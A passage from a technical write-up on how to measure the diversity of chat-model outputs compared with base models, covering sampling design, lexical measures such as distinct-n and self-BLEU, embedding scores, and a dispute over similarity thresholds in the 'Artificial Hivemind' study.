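| Direct prompting | 3.72 | 1.92 |
| Verbalized sampling | 2.35 | 2.38 |
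| "Another one" over several turns | 3.00 | 2.81 |
| One of ten system prompts per answer, without optimization | 3.50 | 2.95 |

Verbalized sampling scored below 3, the quality score for a competent answer to the request, and added less diversity than the other two methods, so it was a poor choice for models this small. The result is weaker evidence about large models, which may be better at writing several answers and probabilities at once.

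*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores selected layers of a chat model to their state before post-training, then applies the same verbalized sampling prompt to the restored and ordinary models. Each condition had 32 calls of four answers each. The restored models gave the most diverse answers in all three model families, with high precision. At least on those open-ended questions, changing the weights therefore brought out variety that the prompt alone did not.

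Lists can also fail because, as *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) points out, verbalized sampling does not require two listed approaches to differ in any particular respect. In the paper's alternative, the model draws a tree of ways to approach a problem, chooses separate paths through it, and writes an answer for each path. Any two paths must diverge at some decision. This method requires an extra call and works only if the model's decisions matter to the reader.

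### Thirty jokes that are only five

Suppose a tester asks a chat model for five jokes in each of six separate calls, and every call returns the same five, as the theory of complete collapse predicts. The 30 jokes form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. A pair has a distance of 1 if the jokes differ and 0 if they are the same.

Each of the five jokes appears six times, which makes 15 identical pairs per joke and 75 in total. The other 360 of the 435 pairs differ, so the average distance is 360/435, or 0.83. That looks close to the maximum of 1, although the samples contain only five distinct jokes.

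The score is so high because the average over pairs barely increases with the size of the repertoire once it has a few jokes. For m equally common jokes, two independent draws differ with probability 1 − 1/m, which is 0.80 for five jokes, 0.90 for ten and 0.98 for fifty. Sampling jokes in lists also raises the average because jokes within a list don't repeat. Of the 435 pairs, 60 come from the same call, and all of those differ. Of the 375 pairs from different calls, 300 (0.80) differ.

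| How the 30 jokes arose | Different jokes | All pairs | Within calls | Between calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six calls, the same five jokes each time | 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Six calls, five new jokes each time | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30 calls for one joke, each drawn from five equally likely jokes | About 5 | About 0.80 | None | About 0.80 |

The advantage of a list is larger in small samples. If a base model chooses independently among five equally likely jokes, five calls produce an average of 3.4 different jokes. A chat model that lists the same five jokes produces all five in one call, so it looks more diverse than the base model even though both have the same repertoire.

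A dice test by Zhang and colleagues has a related weakness, because it checks whether the numbers balance overall but not whether the rolls behave like independent rolls. They had models simulate 600 rolls of a fair die, with five rolls per call for list prompts and verbalized sampling, and compared each number's total with an even spread. Verbalized sampling came closest to even. But a model that never repeated a number within a call could also produce perfectly even totals, even though five fair rolls are all different only about 9% of the time.

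Still, the advantage of lists does not come only from the scoring. Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers per request from 18 models and counted the different ones. Models averaged 13.7 different answers with one answer per call, 18.3 with two, and 27.8 when asked for all possible answers. Since a typical list was much shorter than 27 answers, later calls must have added new ones. However, average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale, and in a related test the answers became about two thirds shorter.

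### Stated probabilities are not draws

A list with probabilities can also serve as a forecast, and a model may describe a spread that its own answers do not show. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared the two for choices of destination airport. Three hundred separate choices at temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0 were concentrated on very few airports, while a single request for a distribution produced a broad one.

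*CogGym* (2026) found that forecasts were also closer to human behaviour. For experiments presented as text, the median divergence between Gemini 3.1 Pro and human participants was 0.11 when the model stated a distribution and 0.29 when the researchers built one from ten separate runs. Ten runs give only a rough distribution even when a model's answers vary, which exaggerates the gap somewhat. *CogGym* also stresses that a stated distribution is the model's prediction of how people vary, while repeated runs show how the model itself varies.

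A good forecast shows that the model still has information about the range of answers, but not that its answers will cover that range when users request one at a time. To measure whether prompting restores that diversity, the tester must draw answers from the stated distribution.

### Making the samples comparable

The simplest correction is to compare equal numbers of answers, since a condition with 150 jokes has more chances to produce something new than one with 30. Equal totals are not enough, however, because 30 direct calls give 30 independent draws, while six calls that return five jokes each give only six. Uncertainty estimates should therefore resample whole calls rather than single answers, as *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* does for its stated distributions. A conversation that keeps asking for "another one" should count as a single call, so the tester needs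 several fresh conversations.

The next step is to report the average distance within calls and between calls separately. For six calls of five answers, the pooled score is

(60 × within + 375 × between) / 435.

In the joke example, the within-call score of 1.00 shows that each list is varied, and the between-call score of 0.80 shows that some jokes recur. The between-call score doesn't show how few different jokes there are, so the tester should also count them. Comparing jokes at the same position across lists can reveal more repetition. If every call gives the five jokes in the same order, the first jokes all match, as they would under direct prompting.

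Making 30 calls and keeping one answer from each matches the base model most closely, because both samples then consist of 30 independent draws. The tester should choose at random which position in the list to keep, since always keeping the first answer may bring back the stock joke, and Liu and colleagues found that later answers tend to be worse. For verbalized sampling, the tester can instead draw an answer according to the stated probabilities, after rescaling them to add up to 1. In Zhang and colleagues' opening example, the probabilities of the five coffee jokes add up to only 0.47.

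Zhang and colleagues used one reply from each call when they simulated conversations about donating to charity, because a conversation can continue with only one reply. They measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and human donations. Averaged over models, the gap was 0.390 under direct prompting, 0.246 when they picked from five replies by stated probability, and 0.198 when they left the number of replies up to the model and picked one at random. Verbalized sampling can therefore still improve on direct prompting when only one answer per call is used. The comparison does not show that using the probabilities made the results worse, because the number of replies changed along with the selection rule.

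Keeping one answer from each list of five discards 120 of 150 jokes. This isn't necessary for measuring average distance, because the between-call score uses all the answers and has the same expected value as the score from one randomly chosen answer per call. The tester does need to discard the extras when counting different jokes, because avoiding repeats within a list directly affects the count.

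A tester can also prompt the base model to write a list, with an opening such as "Five jokes about coffee: 1." Both models then have their earlier jokes in context, and the tester compares whole lists. This is the fairest test for someone who will use the chat model to brainstorm in a single call. Sampling one answer per call is better for someone who will generate thousands of separate texts, or who wants to know whether the prompt has restored the base model's variation between calls.

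## Lexical measures of word variety

Once both models have produced comparable samples, the simplest way to score them is to count words. Lexical measures are based on how often the same words or word sequences recur, so they require neither an embedding model nor a human judge. But they treat two differently worded answers as different even when both express the same idea. This is a serious weakness here, because prompting for variety encourages the model to change its wording.

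### Counting different words

The best-known lexical measure is distinct-n, which comes from *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015). That paper tried to improve chatbots that kept giving safe replies. On film dialogue, four stock phrases such as "I don't know" made up 32% of one system's responses. To calculate distinct-n, the tester pools all the answers and counts their n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words:

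distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams.

A higher score means more diversity, and a score of 1 means no n-gram occurs twice. The original paper divided by the number of words even when it counted two-word sequences. This gives lower scores than the formula above, so distinct-2 values from different papers may not be comparable.

In the time metaphor example, the chat model under direct prompting uses 10 different words out of 42, ignoring case and punctuation, so its distinct-1 is 0.24. The prompted chat model uses 37 out of 39 (0.95), and the base model uses 22 out of 40 (0.55). By this measure, the prompted chat model is 1.7 times as diverse as the base model, although it has three usable ideas and the base model has four.

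The base model scores lower mainly because its answers keep starting with "Time is a". Its four usable metaphors express four different ideas and score 16/26, or 0.62. Without those three opening words, they would score 13/14, or 0.93. The prompted model's first four answers express only one idea, flowing water, but they score 26/27, or 0.96, because each has a different sentence structure and vocabulary.

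Unusable answers can change the score in either direction. The blog footer adds six new words to the base model's total, while the stuttering fragment adds none. Removing only the footer would lower the base model's distinct-1 to 0.48, and removing only the fragment would raise it to 0.67.

Distinct-n also falls as the amount of text grows, because common words inevitably recur. Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), which Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, replaces the total in the denominator with the number of different words one would expect by chance:

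EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]),

where N is the number of different words, C is the total number of words and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the expected number of different words if someone drew C words at random from a vocabulary in which every word was equally likely. Higher again means more diverse. They recommend using the same V for every model, such as 30,522, the vocabulary size of the language model BERT.

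For the base model's 40 words, the expected number of distinct words is 39.97, so EAD and distinct-1 are the same to two decimal places. For 100,000 words, the expected number is about 29,400, so EAD is about 3.4 times distinct-1.

To validate EAD, they asked crowdworkers to rate sets of replies from ten dialogue systems. The rank correlation between score and rating was 0.42 for distinct-1 and 0.62 for EAD on one dataset, and 0.62 and 0.65 on another. However, they told workers to judge the variety of words and to allow for the difficulty of avoiding repetition in longer sentences. The result therefore supports EAD as a measure of word variety, but does not show that it measures the variety of ideas.

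### Measuring overlap between answers

Self-BLEU compares each answer with the others. It adapts BLEU, a score for comparing a machine translation with reference translations. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, treated each generated text as the translation and the rest of the collection as the references. If p₁ is the share of an answer's words that also appear in another answer, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on, then

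BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where b is a penalty for answers shorter than the references. Self-BLEU is the average over all answers, and a lower score means more diversity.

Under direct prompting, "Time is a river that never rests" shares 6 of its 7 words with other answers, 5 of its 6 two-word sequences, 4 of its 5 three-word sequences and 3 of its 4 four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 3/7, and the answer's score is the fourth root of that, 0.81. The three identical answers each score 1, so self-BLEU for the six answers is 0.90.

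The maximum sequence length changes the result. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, text from one model scored 0.92 with sequences of up to two words and 0.41 with sequences of up to five. The number of answers also affects the result, since each extra answer is another chance of a match.

ROUGE-L compares two answers by their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed:

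ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS / (total words in the two answers).

"Time is a thief in soft shoes" and "Time is a worm in the apple" share four words in the same order, "time is a … in", out of 14 words in total, so their ROUGE-L score is 2 × 4/14, or 0.57. Because ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, it can detect a shared sentence pattern even when the words in the middle differ. The tester averages the score over all pairs, and a lower average means more diversity.

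The compression ratio uses ordinary file compression. A program such as gzip shortens text by replacing a repeated string with a pointer to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more. The tester joins all the answers and calculates

compression ratio = original size / compressed size.

A lower ratio means more diversity. Some papers describe the ratio the other way round, but values above 1 normally mean original size divided by compressed size. Six short sentences are too little text for this measure, because the compressed file's fixed overhead would distort the result. The other measures give the following scores for the example.

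| Measure | More diverse if | Base model | Chat model, direct | Chat model, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | Higher | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Distinct-2 | Higher | 0.68 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| EAD, single words | Higher | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Self-BLEU, up to four words | Lower | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| ROUGE-L | Lower | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Usable ideas | Higher | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Every measure correctly ranks direct prompting as the most repetitive condition, but none ranks the base model as more varied than the prompted chat model. Self-BLEU is zero for both, because neither model repeats a four-word sequence across its answers. On the other measures, the prompted model scores as more varied.

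### Variety within one answer

Some lexical measures describe a single text. MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity, is the average length of the word strings that maintain a set level of word variety, according to *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D* (2010). When a text rarely repeats words, each string runs longer before its variety drops below that level, so a higher score means a more varied vocabulary.

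MTLD measures word variety within a single response, so it cannot detect diversity collapse across responses. If a chat model returned the same richly worded paragraph 30 times, the average MTLD would be high even though the responses did not vary. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats MTLD as a property of each response and uses BLEU and ROUGE-L to measure overlap between responses. Distinct-n reflects both repetition within responses and overlap between them when the tester pools the responses, because a word counts as repeated whether it recurs in the same response or in another.

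### Form and content

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether diversity measures respond to differences in meaning or only to differences in wording. They created sets of answers with a known difference in diversity, then checked how well each measure detected it. The tasks were writing the last sentence of a short story, replying to a Reddit comment, and completing a sentence from its first three words.

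In the first experiment, language models wrote sets of ten answers at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. In the second, crowdworkers wrote five answers that differed as much as possible in content and structure, then rephrased one of those answers five times without changing its content. Asked "what did I miss?", a worker might write both "pretty much everything" and "nothing, really" in the varied set, but five versions of "not much" in the set of paraphrases. Each task had 100 sets of each kind, and ten other people rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5.

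The table gives rank correlations with temperature in the first experiment and with the kind of set in the second. Distinct-n here is an average over sequences of one to five words. Because the second experiment has two kinds of set, even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.87.

| What varied | Measure | Story endings | Replies | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
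| | Sentence embeddings | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| | Human rating | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Content | Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| | Sentence embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| | Human rating | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Distinct-n tracked temperature better than human ratings did, but was much worse at detecting variety in content. With the best possible cut-off score for separating varied sets from paraphrases, distinct-n would classify 67% to 77% of sets correctly, compared with 81% to 95% for human ratings and 50% for guessing.

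Tevet and Berant infer from the first experiment that temperature mainly changes the form of text, but some of that change made the text incoherent. At a temperature of 1.1, one story ended "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was". Such nonsense raises distinct-n because it contains unusual word combinations, and the researchers had told human raters to ignore quality.

N-gram measures do not measure diversity of content because they only count matching strings. A good paraphrase replaces most of the original words, so a set of paraphrases can score almost as high as a set of different ideas. Tevet and Berant found that both kinds of set scored close to the maximum, so their scores could differ only slightly.

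The correlations were still above zero because form and content are hard to separate completely. People can express one idea in many ways, but different ideas almost always need different words. When Tevet and Berant asked raters specifically about form, the ratings correlated with the kind of set at 0.35 to 0.56, so the paraphrases probably varied less in wording as well.

They therefore collected 6,000 sets and selected 3,000 in which varied sets and paraphrases had similar distinct-n scores. The correlation for distinct-n is zero in this subset by design, but the correlations for sentence embeddings were still 0.53 to 0.73. Human ratings of a sample of 200 sets per task had correlations of 0.70 to 0.84, so readers can detect differences in content that distinct-n misses.

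Qiu and colleagues' results are more favourable to lexical measures. Annotators rated how similar 90 pairs of chatbot answers were in meaning, and their ratings correlated at 0.54 with BLEU and 0.53 with ROUGE-L. The correlation with embeddings of whole answers was lower, at 0.42, though with only 90 pairs the gap may be partly due to chance.

The two studies are compatible. Independent answers to a question often share words when they share content, so word overlap is a reasonable clue to shared content. Tevet and Berant's workers deliberately broke that link by paraphrasing. Qiu and colleagues also edited some pairs to vary their form, but did not base their whole test on paraphrase. A prompt for diversity may have much the same effect as the instruction to paraphrase, so Tevet and Berant's result is the more relevant warning here, even though their answers were single sentences and their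 models are old.

Lexical diversity can also fall while semantic diversity rises. In Karouzos and colleagues' reasoning models, the final reinforcement learning stage lowered EAD on nearly all tasks but slightly raised embedding diversity on most of them. A fall in lexical diversity therefore does not prove that a model's outputs contain fewer ideas.

### Which measures to report

Many of these measures capture overlapping information. Shaib and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, compared nine scores on news summaries written by six chat models and on text written by journalists. They used 500 articles from each of two collections. The compression ratio correlated moderately to strongly with most other n-gram measures, so reporting it together with several versions of distinct-n adds little information.

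They recommend three scores that overlap less: the compression ratio, self-BLEU and self-repetition. Self-repetition measures how often four-word sequences from one answer occur in others. For each answer it is

log(1 + Σ Nᵢ),

where Nᵢ is the number of other answers that contain the answer's i-th four-word sequence. The tester averages this over the answers, and a lower score means more diversity. Under direct prompting, "Time is a river that never stops" has three sequences that appear in all five other answers and one that appears in two, so it scores log 18, or 2.89. In the base and prompted sets, every answer scores zero.

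One score is not enough, because which model counts as the most repetitive can depend on the measure. On one of the collections, summaries from the chat model StableLM had the highest compression ratio of the six models, 2.72, but a self-BLEU of only 0.002. Summaries from StableBeluga, also a chat model, had the highest self-BLEU, 0.047, but the second-lowest compression ratio, 2.45.

Shaib and colleagues also replaced each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and computed the compression ratio of the result. This score showed the most differences between human and machine summaries, probably because it detects sentence patterns that recur with different words. A version of the pairwise comparison based on BERT embeddings hardly varied between sources, and Shaib and colleagues advise against relying on it.

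The study's recommendations need some adapting for a test of prompted diversity. Each model in the study wrote one summary per article, so the compared texts were about different events. Here, all the answers respond to the same prompt, so the measures may correlate differently. Speed also matters less, because 30 answers make only 435 pairs, whereas self-BLEU and the pairwise scores would have taken an estimated 48 to 800 hours on about 50,000 texts. The study collected no human judgments, so it shows which measures duplicate each other but not which ones match what readers notice.

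A sensible minimum is to report self-BLEU, self-repetition, either distinct-n or the compression ratio, and the average answer length, which affects most of these scores. The tester should also state the n-gram lengths, the value of V for EAD, and whether the software ignored case and punctuation.

### Repetition, templates and stock phrases

Lexical measures are most useful for finding literal repetition. A tester can begin by counting identical answers. Under direct prompting, half of the answers are the same sentence. If a prompted chat model still returns many identical answers, it has clearly not regained the base model's variety, and no more elaborate measure is needed.

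Listing the sequences that occur in the most answers then reveals templates. All six direct answers contain "time is a river that never", with only the last word changing. *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026) similarly uses EAD on two-word sequences to detect synthetic text that relies on a few scaffold phrases. The paper notes that a passage can depend on such phrases even when its overall vocabulary is reasonably varied.

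Openings and closings are worth checking separately. Qiu and colleagues found that, across 18 models, these were the most distinctive of 25 measured features. The average distance between opening templates was 0.07 for two answers from the same model and 0.32 for answers from different models. A chat model may therefore begin every reply much the same way while the rest varies, or use a new greeting each time and then repeat the same metaphor. Scoring the answers with and without their first sentence distinguishes these cases.

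Lexical measures can also detect a broader loss of stylistic variety when the texts are of similar length. Shaib and colleagues reanalysed essays of about 370 words that people had written alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. The compression ratio, which rises with repetition, was 2.90 for people writing alone, 2.94 with GPT-3 and 3.06 with InstructGPT. The other reported measures gave the same order. The differences are small, and they reflect repetition in the essays' wording rather than the number of arguments the writers made.

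## Embedding measures and their reference level

Researchers use embeddings to detect similarities in meaning that word counts miss. Developers train embedding models mainly to match texts on related subjects, which works well for search engines but less well for comparing answers to the same prompt. Every usable answer to "Write a metaphor about time" is on the same topic, so all of them get fairly similar embeddings. To interpret a similarity score, a tester therefore needs a reference level, which is the score that two different ideas normally get. Two research groups disagree about what that level is.

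### Three scores from the same embeddings

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

The cosine similarity of the two-number embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) is 0.8. A score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the embedding model represents the texts as having almost nothing in common.

The usual diversity score is the mean pairwise cosine distance. For n answers it is

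D = 1 − (average cosine similarity over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs).

If three answers have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, D is 0.2. Zhang and colleagues' diversity score is D multiplied by 100. Some papers instead report Rao's quadratic entropy, which also counts each answer's zero distance from itself. This makes it lower than D by a sixth for six answers and by 2% for 50.

The Vendi score expresses diversity as a number of answers. The tester puts the similarities in an n × n table, with 1 for each answer's similarity to itself, divides the table by n and finds its eigenvalues λ. These add up to 1, and each gives the share of the set that lies along one independent direction. Then

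Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ).

The score is 1 if all n answers are identical and n if they have nothing in common. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so a similarity of 0.70 gives a score of 1.53.

Effective rank counts the directions in which the answers spread. The tester subtracts the average embedding from every answer, finds the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of what remains, and divides them by their sum to get shares p:

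effective rank = exp(−Σ p log p).

The subtraction makes the effective rank independent of how far apart the answers are. For example, three equally similar answers have an effective rank of 2 whether their similarity is 0.99 or 0.10. Without the subtraction, the effective rank would equal the Vendi score.

Effective rank is a poor detector of collapse when used alone. Schaeffer and colleagues compared metaphors on twelve topics, and each model's answers about time were the most alike, with an average similarity of 0.854. Yet time was the second most diverse topic by effective rank, because most of its answers were river metaphors whose small differences pointed in many directions.

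The score also depends on whether the answers come from one model or several. Averaged over the twelve topics, Rao's quadratic entropy was 0.191 within a single model and 0.341 for the pooled answers of all 15 models. A published score for several models together is therefore not a suitable reference level for a single model.

### Scoring the metaphors

The similarities between the example answers have to be invented too. Suppose that:

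- the direct answers have an average similarity of 0.95 (the three identical ones score 1 with each other, and every other pair about 0.94);
- other pairs with the same idea score 0.85;
- pairs with different ideas score 0.70;
- any pair that includes the blog footer or the stuttering fragment scores 0.11.

The last two figures are close to real measurements described below.

Of the 15 pairs of prompted answers, six share the idea of flowing water and nine do not, so D is (6 × 0.15 + 9 × 0.30)/15, or 0.24. The four usable base answers all have different ideas, so their D is 0.30. Including the two unusable texts raises the base model's score to (6 × 0.30 + 9 × 0.89)/15, or 0.65.

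| Answers | Number | Mean distance D | Vendi score | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, direct | 6 | 0.05 | 1.24 | 2.83 |
| Chat model, prompted | 6 | 0.24 | 2.21 | 4.46 |
| Base model, usable only | 4 | 0.30 | 2.18 | 3.00 |
| Base model, all | 6 | 0.65 | 3.96 | 3.94 |

The recovery ratio is prompted diversity divided by base-model diversity on the same measure. Using D, the ratio is 80% when only the usable base-model answers are counted and 37% when all of them are, with the same chat-model answers in both calculations. The footer and the fragment account for 82% of the total distance in the base model's set, so a tester who leaves such texts in is mostly measuring how often the base model fails to answer.

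The prompted answers have a higher Vendi score and effective rank than the usable base answers only because there are six prompted answers and four base answers. The two scores, averaged over every possible choice of four prompted answers, fall to 1.92 and 2.77, below the base model's 2.18 and 3.00. D doesn't have this problem, because its expected value is the same for random samples of any size. A tester who reports the Vendi score or effective rank needs to cut all the sets to the same size after discarding unusable answers.

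Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, remove the noise differently. They asked base and chat models for the best solution to climate change, using 64 wordings and collecting 50 answers to each. GPT-5 mini extracted the relevant key terms from each answer, and they calculated D for the terms. A blog footer contains no climate solution, so it adds no terms. They kept repeated terms so that a model that keeps naming solar power scores lower.

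GPT-5 mini found 94% of the key terms in 195 hand-annotated answers. The method should also work for metaphors, where the key terms would be words like "river" and "thief". But an answer that lists five solutions counts five times as much as an answer with one, which could favour a chat model that tends to write lists.

### Whether readers agree with the scores

Qiu and colleagues checked embedding similarity against human judgment on the same 90 pairs of answers they used to test BLEU and ROUGE-L. The pairs covered a wide range of embedding similarity. Eight annotators rated the pairs, with three assigned to each. They first rated overall similarity from 1 to 5. A day later, they rated the same pairs for similarity in meaning and in form (layout, structure and style).

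Against the correlation of 0.417 between whole-answer embeddings and the ratings of meaning, a second measure, which uses the same embedding model one sentence at a time, reached 0.606. For each sentence in answer A, it finds the most similar sentence in answer B, and the average of these best matches is P. The same calculation from B to A gives R, and the score is

2PR / (P + R).

Suppose A has two sentences, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 to B's only sentence. Then P is 0.7, R is 0.9 and the score is 0.79. The second sentence in A lowers the score because nothing in B corresponds to it. A single embedding of the whole answer may capture only the general topic and miss this difference.

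With 90 pairs, the usual approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.23 to 0.57 for the first correlation and 0.46 to 0.72 for the second, so the advantage of sentence matching is plausible but not certain. The advantage disappears when each answer is a single sentence, such as a one-line metaphor, because P and R then both equal the similarity of the two answers.

A whole-answer embedding can miss a contradiction between two answers. In one pair with a similarity of 0.852, both answers explain what a linear graph is. But one says that the two end points have a single connection each, and the other says that every point has two, which would make the graph a closed loop. Annotators gave the pair 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

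Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.140 with the form ratings, too weak to distinguish from chance in this sample. Annotators' form ratings depended most on whether both answers used lists (0.590), which embedding similarity hardly reflected. This is mostly an advantage when testing whether ideas have come back, because a chat model can't raise its score much by switching between bullet points and paragraphs. However, it also means that embeddings miss much of the variety in form that someone who wants varied writing would care about. Annotators' overall ratings depended mainly on meaning, but form still affected them when meaning was held constant.

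The choice between whole answers and sentences can reverse a conclusion, such as whether models are converging. Qiu and colleagues also compared models from five families released between 2024 and 2026. The distance between different models' answers fell by 10.0% when they embedded whole answers but rose by 9.6% when they matched sentences.

These results fit Tevet and Berant's earlier test, in which sentence embeddings detected differences in content better than distinct-n but worse than people did. Embedding scores are usable evidence about meaning, as long as no particular value is treated as proof.

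### The dispute over 0.8

*Artificial Hivemind* treats an average cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Its main results cover 25 chat models, each of which answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. For each model and request, the researchers averaged the similarity over all pairs of answers. The average was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. Answers from different models were also close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. For comparison, answers paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

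The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026). An average similarity above 0.8 looks like a drastic loss of variety when compared with 0.1 or 0.2.

Schaeffer and colleagues object that this comparison is far too easy to pass. They repeated it with some of the original answers and got a median of about 0.11. A random pair might consist of a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible replies to the same request, whether from people or models, will be more alike than that because they share a subject, vocabulary and format.

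They propose a stricter comparison, between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They identified such pairs in two ways. For 15 requests, the language model Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers per request and assigned each answer one core idea based only on its text. For 50 requests, an algorithm grouped answers with similar embeddings, and they took pairs from different groups. The last row of the table gives the original paper's figures for pairs of answers to the same request.

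| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | Not given | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas by label | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different groups of embeddings | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, any ideas | Not given | 81% | 61% |

A similarity above 0.7 is thus normal for two different ideas, and a fifth to a third of such pairs exceed 0.8. The grouping method is somewhat circular because the same embeddings define the groups and measure the distance between them. The labels avoid this circularity and gave nearly the same median.

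Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not explain everything. Answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 similarity about two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs in their comparison (61% against 32% or 20%). The 61% comes from a test with min-p sampling, which discards unlikely tokens more strictly when the model is confident. The share was at least as high with ordinary sampling, so the unexplained difference could be larger.

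The gap could also be smaller if it counted only repeated ideas. The 61% describes answers from one model at a time, whereas the different-idea pairs come from a pool of 43 models, so most of them contain answers from two different models. Some of the gap may therefore come from each model's own way of writing about a subject. Unrelated answers scored 0.111 within a model and 0.109 across models, so style adds almost nothing to the score when the topics differ. Nobody has measured how much it adds when the topic is the same.

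Similarity is also a weak indicator of whether any single pair shares an idea. A randomly chosen same-idea pair has higher similarity than a randomly chosen different-idea pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the running example, same-idea pairs always have the higher similarity, which is tidier than real data.

A fixed threshold is even harder to defend across requests. For the 15 labelled requests, the typical similarity between different ideas ranged from 0.33 to 0.81. Some requests leave little room for different answers. *Artificial Hivemind* includes a request to paraphrase a sentence about a web domain, where all good answers must mean the same thing. When *Artificial Hivemind* asked people how many reasonable answers a sample of its requests allowed, 19% of the replies were "fewer than 3" and 35% were "more than 20". However, such limits explain only a little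 of the high similarity in its results. Requests that at least one person had put in the "more than 20" category still had an average similarity of 0.800, compared with 0.837 for the rest.

Another statistic has the same weakness. For each request, the original researchers pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models, took the 50 most similar and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight, which they took as a sign that models are hard to tell apart. If every model wrote in its own separate way, the count would be one. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that a random draw of 50 answers would include about 22 models. Eight is closer to full separation than to full mixing, but it can't count as evidence for either side unless we know what count 25 truly varied writers would produce.

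The *Artificial Hivemind* team does not seem to have published a separate reply. One version of the paper accepts the central objection, calling the random pairs "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence". It also describes changes to training as one part of a broader solution, a milder position than the one its critics quote. The remaining dispute is over how much of the similarity is convergence, and the stricter comparison puts that share well above zero.

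Neither side has human answers to the same requests, which would show whether chat models' answers are less varied than people's. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, so human writers might favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants on three requests. They left out the results because they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

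The missing human answers matter less for a test of prompted diversity, because the standard of comparison is the base model. But the original study didn't include base models either, so although its figures measure how similar chat models' answers are, we can't tell from them how much of that similarity arose in post-training.

### One river, not two clusters

The two papers also disagree about the shape of the collapse. *Artificial Hivemind* plots the embeddings of 1,250 metaphors about time, using principal component analysis to project them onto the two directions along which they vary most. It reports two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

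Such a two-dimensional plot discards most of the variation, so points that overlap in it may be far apart in the full space. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of metaphors, two directions captured between 25% and 41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model. In the answers from 43 other models, which they obtained from the original team, two directions captured 18% to 19%.

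They then applied three clustering methods to the full embeddings or to long slices of them. On the original team's time metaphors, the first method found more than 40 clusters, the second five and the third four. With coarser settings, the second and third methods each found exactly two. The counts also depended on the number of answers. With 750 of these metaphors instead of 2,150, the second method found two or three clusters and the third found between one and three. These results are good evidence against a tight pair of clusters, but they also mean that a cluster count shouldn't be reported as the number of ideas.

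The labels show this more clearly. Claude Fable 5 found a river in 90.2% of the original team's time metaphors, a thief, the second most common, in 4.5%, and weaving in 3.3%. In Schaeffer and colleagues' newer sample, the river's share was 80.5%, and most of the rarer ideas came from answers that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, 85.1% used a river.

The description of two clusters is therefore wrong, but the correction points to less diversity, because one idea dominates the responses to this request even more than the original plot suggested. The critics have a stronger argument that time is a poor example to generalise from. Average similarity within a model ranged from 0.741 for metaphors about food to 0.854 for metaphors about time, and only six of the twelve topics were above 0.8.

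For testing a prompt, the rare ideas matter more than the number of clusters. If chat models sometimes produce a glacier or a candle without being asked for variety, a better prompt could elicit such ideas more often. Schaeffer and colleagues make this argument for prompting as a remedy, but they did not check whether every model produces these rare ideas or only a few do.

### Building a reference level

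A reference that is too distant can hide a real difference as easily as it can exaggerate one. Qiu and colleagues put their measures on a common scale with

N = (random − between) / (random − within),

where each term is an average distance: between unrelated answers, between different models' answers to one request, and between one model's answers to it. For embeddings these were 0.895, 0.176 and 0.101, so N is 0.905, close to the maximum of 1. That suggests that different models are nearly as alike as one model is to itself. But 0.176 is 74% larger than 0.101. The difference looks small only because unrelated answers are so far away from both. Qiu and colleagues use N just to rank their measures, and they report the raw distances next to it.

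A more informative reference comes from the answers themselves. For each request, the tester can:
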